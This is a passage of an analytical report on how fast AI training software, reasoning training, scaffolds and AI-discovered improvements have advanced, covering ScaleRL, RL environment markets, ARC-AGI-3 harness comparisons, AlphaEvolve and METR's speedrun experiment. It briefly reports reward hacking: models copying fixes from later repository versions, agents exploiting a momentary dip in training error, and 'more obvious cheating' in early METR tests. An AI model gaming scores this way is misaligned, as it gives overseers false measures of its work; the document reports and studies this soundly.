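| --- | --- |
| Keep the chips that write attempts running while others update the model | Steeper, with about the same ceiling |
| Replace the DAPO formula for updating the model with a newer one, CISPO | Higher ceiling |
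| Use more precise numbers in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Allow about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, with a higher ceiling |
| Use larger batches of problems | Slower at first, with a higher ceiling |

Using more precise numbers gives a surprisingly large gain for such an ordinary change. One group of chips generates the model's attempts and another updates the model. Small rounding differences between the two groups distort the updates, and greater precision reduces those differences.

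Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted one component at a time. This time, the performance ceiling hardly changed. Going back to DAPO mostly made training less efficient, lowering the efficiency exponent B from 2.01 to 1.77, and removing the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The gains from the components overlap, as did those from changes to the Transformer.

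The ceilings also make it hard to state a single compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an older recipe has a ceiling of 0.52 and a newer one has a ceiling of 0.61, and both have a starting score of 0.30, the same C_mid, and B equal to 1. The extra compute the older recipe needs to match the newer one then depends on the target score.

| Target score | Compute needed by the older recipe, relative to the newer one |
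| --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 1.8x |
| 0.45 | 2.3x |
| 0.50 | 5.5x |
| 0.51 | 10x |
| 0.52 or higher | No amount is enough |

For ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. Other work suggests that such predictions won't always be this accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found predictable trends in two video games, but in one of them the best model size did not rise steadily with compute. They argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the reliability of fitted curves varied with the training mixture and the subject tested.

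Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed up in *IsoCompute Playbook* by studying how to divide a fixed compute budget. They found that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the budget and then levels off, at around 512 in one setting. On hard problems, the extra attempts help the model find rare solutions. Khatri and colleagues, who tried only 8 to 32 attempts, had found that the number hardly mattered.

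### Method, compute and environments

It is easy to mistake gains from longer training or new tasks for gains from a better method. A better method gets more out of the same compute and the same tasks. Training for longer only moves a developer further along an existing curve, so it isn't software progress. New tasks count as software progress, but they produce a new curve because the equation above assumes fixed training data.

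Compute for reasoning training has grown very quickly. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of only about $1 million for this phase of R1, the version DeepSeek developed for users. OpenAI increased the compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI did much the same between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* points out that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon match the total compute of the largest runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4x a year.

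Growth in reinforcement learning compute accounts for part of what looks like better software. According to *How well does RL scale?*, the tenfold increase in this compute from o1 to o3 improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. GPT-5's advantage over o3 fits the same pattern if OpenAI increased the compute tenfold again.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the training tasks more directly. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B twice with the same compute and number of tokens, changing only the mix of environments, tasks, attempts and scoring. The success rates of the two runs differed by 14 percentage points. An environment is the setting in which the model works, such as a code repository or a simulated shop, and can support many tasks.

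They varied one quantity at a time to find out which part of the mix mattered. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a power law to the part that training could remove. The exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts per task, so doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of that removable error, doubling the tasks 16%, and doubling the attempts per task 7%. Extra tasks barely helped when there were few environments. These results are compatible with *IsoCompute Playbook*, where extra attempts helped up to a point, because its set of problems was fixed.

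Allocating the budget according to these results was up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the common practice of adding attempts. DeepSeek's experience with new tasks and environments for V4.1-Flash is consistent with this finding.

### What laboratories buy and build

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). Specialised start-ups sell environments, as do companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Labs also build their own, partly to keep their priorities secret. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and demand is now growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. To simulate this work, builders copy applications like Slack or Excel.

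| Item | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is still small compared with spending on compute. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

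Buyers worry most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the same repository and copy the fix. Tasks must also be possible but not too easy. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one would drop a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Tasks therefore become too easy as models improve, and someone has to keep making new ones.

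### Tasks and graders that models write

Language models already provide some of the training signal by scoring answers against a list of criteria. They can also write the tasks. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent interprets a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty", another writes the tasks and scoring rules, and a third checks them, catching impossible tasks such as fetching tomorrow's emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 1,040 environments this way for $80, or about 8 cents each. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes each task together with a program that tests whether the task can be done and later grades the attempts.

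Quality is a serious problem. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of tasks in raw model-written environments were feasible, and that up to three rounds of automated repair raised this to 90.7%. Models trained on the unrepaired versions did poorly because flaws in the environments caused many of the models' failures. Feasible tasks can still be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that models can often solve tasks written in a single pass by another model of similar ability, even when the wording makes the tasks look hard. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because people "vibe code a buggy website", and another worried about contractors secretly using language models.

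Cheap tasks also save less than the 8 cents suggests. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that labs spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. Getting a task for free would lower the total cost by only 8% if the task would otherwise cost $200 to write, and by 45% if it would cost $2,000. A broken task could waste the whole $2,400 of compute.

There is some evidence that models learn from these environments. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, had models assemble 5,465 environments from reusable parts, and one round of automated revision raised the share of solvable ones from 71.6% to 88.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on these environments raised one Qwen model's score on AutomationBench, a test of automating work, from 16.0% to 32.0%. Some of that gain could be distillation, if a stronger model supplied the example solutions. Reinforcement learning with the automated graders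 raised a newer Qwen model's score only from 37.6% to 40.3%.

Models may be able to supply only a limited share of the training material. He and colleagues estimate that training starts to break down at about 9.4 synthetic environments, 3.4 synthetic tasks, or 1.4 synthetic attempts for each real one. They link this order to how closely each kind of data is tied to facts outside the model.

People designed all of these systems and decided what the models should practise. Even at $200 each, having people write *LegoEnv*'s 5,465 environments would have cost about $1.1 million, easily affordable for a leading lab but not for most university groups. For a leading lab, AI mainly makes this work cheaper and faster. The published examples come mostly from outside the leading labs, and they don't show what share of the tasks at OpenAI or Anthropic were written by AI.

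### Why there is no annual rate

Many people credit reinforcement learning and reasoning training with much of AI's recent progress. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major capability gains to more reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. But neither source includes an estimate of how fast the software for this stage has improved. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that the main published rate he could find was 3x a year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

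Ho and Berg's 10x estimate can't fill the gap, because it measures a single step. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and a preview of o1 in September, and a gain of 10x in four months would be 1,000x a year if it continued at that pace. Estimating a trend would require measuring many such steps, which Ho and Berg couldn't do for most other companies. They had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. The gain is especially hard to measure for DeepSeek's models because DeepSeek partly distilled V3, the base model for R1, from an earlier version of R1, so the base model already included some of the gain from reasoning.

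The gains that individual papers report also cannot be multiplied together. *Learn from the Gap* (2026), for example, claims up to 2.14 times faster training on visual reasoning problems, but papers use different baselines and tasks, and the ScaleRL experiments show how much such gains can overlap.

A proper estimate would require applying recipes from several years to the same base model and tasks. Khatri and colleagues come closest by comparing ScaleRL with four other published recipes, but all five date from 2025. The result might also depend on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pre-training error scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. With the same recipe and a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, a larger model in the ScaleRL experiments beat the 8-billion-parameter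 one.

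## Experiments on prompting, tools and scaffolding

Reasoning training changes a model's parameters. Developers can also keep the parameters fixed and change the prompt, the tools or the program that calls the model. These changes are easy to test because anyone with access to the model can give it the same questions with and without them. But many of them use more compute per question, and a method that helps one model may do little for the next, so it is hard to say how much they have added to AI's progress.

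### What people add to a finished model

Language models do badly on problems with several dependent steps if they have to answer at once. Chain-of-thought prompting helps by showing the model a few worked solutions to imitate, so that it writes out the steps before answering. In the original experiments, the benefit usually grew with model size. Reasoning models learn to write out their steps in training, so users rarely need to ask for it now.

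To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as a search query. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Early models needed a little training to use tools. For WebGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 6,200 examples of people using a web browser. This training took about 0.01% as much compute as pre-training.

With repeated sampling, the model attempts the same problem many times and a selection rule picks the answer. Majority voting, for example, picks the most common answer. AlphaCode, a system from DeepMind, wrote thousands of programs for each coding problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on extra tests and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups.

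In an agent loop, the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses its next action. A task from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real projects, can serve as an example. A security scanner has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the folder name without the ending, so that "Sample.app" appears as "Sample". Suppose the scanner has a bug and leaves the ending on. An agent with access to a command line might fix it like this:

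1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and explains how to request a command.
2. The model asks to search the code for the place that handles application names. The scaffold runs the search and adds the output to the conversation.
3. The model opens the file and sees that the code uses the folder name unchanged.
4. It edits the code to remove ".app" and runs the project's tests. One test fails, because the edit also shortens names that the scanner had read correctly.
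5. The model reads the error message, limits the edit to unreadable names and runs the tests again. They pass, so it stops.
6. The scaffold saves the changes. A separate program applies them to a clean copy of the project and runs tests that the model has never seen.

The scaffold determines what the model can see and do at each step. One very simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has roughly 100 lines of code. It gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Other scaffolds add tools for searching and editing files, or summarise the conversation when it gets long.

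The real task also shows how a faulty benchmark can make models look weaker than they are. The original instructions did not mention removing ".app", and every agent failed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected the instructions, and all five systems tested afterward solved the task.

### Converting the gains into training compute

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to express such gains as training compute. They searched published results for cases where a smaller model with some method beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's is a lower bound on the method's compute-equivalent gain.

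One of their cases is verification, a form of repeated sampling that OpenAI researchers tested on the GSM8K word problems. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-3, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with verification beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it. Both had trained on the same amount of text, and the larger one had used about 26 times as much compute, so verification was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the pre-training compute.

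When no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues had to estimate how scores rise with compute. For example, a later study raised accuracy by 8 percentage points by training the judge on whether each step of a solution was right, instead of only the final answer. In the same study, a model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

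| Method | Gain in training compute | Run-time compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on one set of language tests, about 2x on two other tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | About 13x | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text in a database | 43x on Wikipedia text, almost none on two other tests | Up to 1.1 times as much |
| Verification with 100 attempts | Over 26x | 200 times as much |
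| Judging each step of a solution | About 8x on top of ordinary verification | Unchanged |

Most of the methods studied had gains above 5x, and some were above 20x. These figures describe GPT-3, PaLM and other models of that time, and can't be applied to current ones. The 9x gain for chain-of-thought prompting came from a model that would otherwise have answered immediately. A current reasoning model already works through the problem before answering, so the same prompt adds much less. The inventors of each method also chose which benchmarks to report, and probably favoured ones where it did well.

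Adding the old figures to later ones would also count some progress twice. Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning training both make a model write out its reasoning, so the 9x gain from the prompting overlaps with the roughly 10x gain that Ho and Berg estimated for the training.

A model can't do most agent tasks without a scaffold, so Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different scaffolds on the same benchmark instead. They found little data for this in 2023, but researchers have since published many of these comparisons.

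### Two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the benchmark's developer, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

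The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A model can carry notes it writes from one request to the next, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, this meant keeping the private reasoning and using "compaction", which condenses a long conversation to fit in the model's input.

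| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best scores came from different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to max in both harnesses, Astra scored 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, and the cost was a third lower. The choice of scaffold mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness with reasoning set to max.

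In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a scaffold that makes its models look good, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

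This is only partly a gain from scaffolding. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex already let them do so. The Standard harness does not, which may explain much of the 36-point gap. ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses would greatly exaggerate progress between models. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

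### How much of the variance each explains

The ARC-AGI-3 tests show how much a scaffold can matter for one model, but researchers have to vary both models and scaffolds to compare their importance. They can then split the variance in success among the task, the model, the scaffold and particular pairings of model and scaffold.

Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks in their corrected benchmark.

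| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The pairing of model and scaffold explained another 0.4%, and most of the remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task. *MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes counting the pairings as part of the scaffold's share. Doing that here would raise the scaffold's share to about 0.65%, a quarter of the model's.

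Both shares are small partly because every combination solves between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which leaves little variation for either the model or the scaffold to explain. All three scaffolds were also suitable for coding.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses more varied data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks. Its main analysis covers 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The log-odds of success had a standard deviation of 0.78 between models and 0.79 between scaffolds. Switching to a model or scaffold one standard deviation better would raise a 50% success rate to about 69%. Models and scaffolds each account for roughly 3% of the total variance, calculated by dividing the square of each standard deviation by that total.

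The estimate for scaffolds is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74, compared with 0.52 to 1.07 for models. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. The data therefore don't show whether models or scaffolds matter more overall, but they suggest that changing the scaffold can affect which tasks a system solves without improving its total score.

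Some models' scores on this leaderboard depend heavily on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also used data from the leaderboard and concluded that the scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the model.

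How much these results differ from those of Dan and colleagues depends heavily on which scaffolds are compared. With strong models and scaffolds suited to coding, the choice of scaffold usually makes little difference, but it can matter as much as the choice of model when the comparison includes a scaffold poorly suited to the task. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports an intermediate result on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of real programming problems, where switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

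Small experiments can also make the effect look more certain than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four scaffolds on simulated customer service. GPT-4o's success rate varied by 27 percentage points depending on the scaffold, but each combination had only 15 tasks, so the gap was four tasks. The setup of the computers running a coding benchmark can also change the results by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, 13 attempts failed because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used.

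### Are the gains bought with run-time compute?

Sceptics can object that a scaffold doesn't improve the software if it only makes the model do more work per question. The objection largely applies to repeated sampling. In the verification experiment, having the small model write 100 solutions and the judge rate them all took about seven times as much compute per question as one answer from the 175-billion-parameter model.

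Verification could still save compute overall if people used the system for fewer than roughly 700 million questions. At about 200 tokens per solution, that is the point where the small model's extra work would use as much compute as the larger model's extra training.

AlphaCode showed a similar trade-off between training compute and compute per problem. A 300-million-parameter version with a million attempts per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version with 1,000 attempts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. But even allowing for its size, the smaller model used around 33 times as much compute per problem.

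The objection doesn't hold for the scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, where better scores came with lower token use. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled with about a sixth of the output tokens. The models kept their earlier reasoning, so they didn't have to repeat it.

Dan and colleagues also found that the scaffold could change token use considerably without changing the score much. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although its success rates were only 1.5 points apart. The median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so using more tokens didn't mean that an agent was doing better.

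### Do later models absorb the gains?

If each new model learns to do what the last scaffold did for it, gains from scaffolding won't add up over time. Some results from SWE-bench Verified fit this idea. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. Scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

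The gap would shrink somewhat as scores approached 100% even if scaffolds remained just as useful. But on the log-odds scale, which partly corrects for this, the gap still fell from about 0.83 to 0.24. The comparison is imperfect because the later range covers only three scaffolds and combines results from two models. In contrast, replacing an older Claude model with a newer one added about 24 points in each of two scaffolds.

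Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that scaffolding had brought very little improvement in general-purpose autonomous software engineering. He thinks developers can get most or all of the benefit of an elaborate scaffold by giving a model a few general tools and training it with reinforcement learning. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as writing kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. He also expects scaffolding to matter more if AI systems start writing large numbers of scaffolds.

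Several later comparisons support him. With Claude Opus 4.5, the 100-line mini-swe-agent scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 77.6% for OpenHands, a much more elaborate scaffold. The cloud company Vercel reportedly raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial agents with METR's own scaffolds, one of which is a basic loop like the one in the bug example. Neither agent outperformed METR's scaffolds on the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could complete.

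Others think simple tests miss much of the benefit. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that much of the recent gain in real-world capability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse. METR's comparison is fairly direct evidence against the claim about its scaffold. It is weaker evidence on the source of real-world gains, because these products could also help programmers by making it easier to direct the model and review its work, which METR's tasks don't measure.

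Stronger counterexamples come from outside general software engineering. Perplexity, an AI search company, partly reproduced OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. Perplexity's version scored about 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's. Perplexity apparently built it in around two weeks, which suggests that the company relied mainly on a scaffold and did little new training. Scaffolds designed for a particular model can help too. Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with xAI's own scaffold than with SWE-agent.

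The ARC-AGI-3 results show that better models can still depend heavily on their scaffolds. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning and using compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, and the Provider Adapter added 36 points for the more capable Astra on a private set. The two tests used different games and slightly different scaffolds, so they don't show that the benefit grew. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning will probably continue to need a scaffold that preserves it.

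However, a large gap between two scaffolds doesn't show that scaffolds have improved over time. Measuring their progress would require running old and new scaffolds with both old and new models. Epoch AI came close in February 2026, when it upgraded its tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports significantly higher scores, but Epoch had also changed the test environments and allowed more tokens, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the scaffold. None of these comparisons gives an annual rate of progress for scaffolding.

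Models can now also build some of the helper programs that people used to supply. In a separate test on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and another to predict how the guards would move. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

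## Improvements found by AI systems

In the examples so far, AI mostly did work that people had planned, such as rating web pages, rewriting them and building practice tasks. AI systems have also found improvements themselves, usually by trying many changes to a program and keeping the ones that scored better. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether AI has driven software progress. To judge each case, you need to know who chose the goal and the scoring method, how good the starting point was, how much the search cost, and whether the gain held up in larger models or in a model that people use.

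### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models improve computer code, provided that another program can score the result. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of proposing, testing and selecting changes:

1. An engineer supplies a complete working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
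2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with some other versions and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit, usually as a set of lines to find and new lines to put in their place.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program. It can start with small or easy tests, so that faulty versions fail cheaply.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

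A program tests each of AlphaEvolve's proposals, so a bad idea wastes little more than the compute used to test it. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals and can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions and changed at most 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also works better with better language models. Its main limitation is that it can't be used where a person has to run the experiment by hand.

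The most relevant result is a faster kernel for training Gemini. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which the code splits into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found better rules for choosing the blocks than the ones experts had written. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The total saving is much smaller because this kernel takes up only a small part of training time. If the new version does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls by about 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that kernels in general have limited room for improvement. One that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

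AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is still the clearest published case of AI speeding up the training of a frontier model. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of its own underlying models. The kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, so it saves chip time but not FLOP. People chose the goal and the scoring method. Google DeepMind doesn't report what the search cost, but says this kind of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Experts could probably have found a similar improvement eventually, in which case AI's contribution was to find it sooner and with less work.

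AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025 and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much training time that saved, if any. A third result, a simpler circuit for a future AI chip, is a hardware improvement, so it doesn't count as software progress.

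A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a core part of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The announcement has no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it includes some much larger gains from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, trained and ran its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. Without knowing how well these companies had tuned their code beforehand, we can't tell whether AlphaEvolve found something new or fixed ordinary inefficiencies.

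Choosing the goal and the score can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, the experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. These findings are compatible because starting a search takes much less time than working out what it should search for.

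### Agents on small training runs

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler loop. A coding agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Karpathy chose the goal and the score. He then left an agent for about two days to tune nanochat, his code for training small chat models. It tried around 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped.

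Karpathy reported that these changes also worked on a 24-layer model, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Several corrected things he had missed. For example, a missing multiplier had left the model's attention too spread out, and one group of parameters had no regularisation, a technique that helps prevent overfitting. The gain was real, but it came partly from fixing fairly simple problems in the code, and it may not carry over to frontier models, which are much larger than a 24-layer nanochat model.

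The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test, because dozens of people have already looked for ways to save time. METR identifies the four AI systems that share credit for records with people:

- Hiverge improved how the chips divide up the training work and how the network uses its shortcut connections.
- Locus, from Intology, combined the steps of the error calculation into one kernel.
- Aster, from Aster Lab, made a kernel's use of memory more efficient.
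- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and added a training stage with shorter texts.

Station also found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the compiled code ignore one of its settings. METR rates all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but they look similar to recent human ones. Each record since January 2025 has cut training time by about 1.3% on average. If the AI entries were average, together they would have cut it by about 5%. The teams haven't disclosed how much compute they used, and it isn't clear how closely people directed the systems.

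*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce known improvements, rather than discover new ones. It used 19 steps in the speedrun's history. At each step, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the speed of the next. Agents often fell short, even with detailed hints about what the next contributor had done.

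It would be hard to repeat this test fairly with newer models, because an agent that starts from an old record may recall later improvements instead of finding them. When METR started Claude Opus 4.7 from a record set in November 2024, the agent wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one that a person had introduced after that record. GPT-5.5 didn't mention remembering anything, but it used ideas very similar to those in several later records.

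### What $10,000 buys on a well-tuned task

METR (2026) avoided most of this problem by starting six models from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. When asked, none of the models showed any knowledge of later records. METR gave each agent up to $10,000 and five days, with constant access to 32 H100 chips. It took the goal and the scoring from the speedrun's rules. In most runs, about 70% to 90% of the money was spent on experiments and the rest on the models.

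At first, all the agents seemed to make progress. When METR reran their solutions, more than 40 times each for the main ones, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had achieved a real speedup of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

Searches like this produce false gains because training times and errors vary randomly from run to run. An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best will often keep one that scored well by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If none of them had any effect and measured times varied with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the luckiest would still look about 0.9% faster, close to the size of the real gains in this experiment.

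METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes would be acceptable as contributions. The speedups below are estimates for individual changes, made before the final reruns.

| Change | Model | Estimated speedup | Maintainer's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train for fewer steps, with a larger share on long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% to 0.8% | Accept, good |
| Let words refer to a shorter stretch of earlier text in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | About 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
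| Keep training past the planned end and stop as soon as the error reaches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Average the last layer's parameters over recent steps for the final check | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| Stop updating much of the network once the error is almost at the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| Load the training text more efficiently | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Accept, good |

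The acceptable changes produced speedups of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, roughly 60% and 50% of their respective totals. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's faster loading, which the agent found by measuring how long each training step took, much as a human engineer might. But the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models.

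The rejected changes depend too closely on the exact target. Training error fluctuates, so stopping the first time it reaches 3.28 can exploit a brief dip. METR regards this as a special case of reward hacking, though the maintainer thinks some of the underlying techniques are reasonable. More obvious cheating also occurred in early versions of the test, so METR took control of the timer, calculated the error itself and checked that the model hadn't been trained in advance.

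For comparison, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to make the speedrun code 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that costs roughly $2,500, so $10,000 of human labour would make the code about 4% faster. Agents are better value on small budgets, but people are more cost-effective above the agent's "expenditure horizon", which METR defines as the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The estimates depend heavily on what human progress costs.

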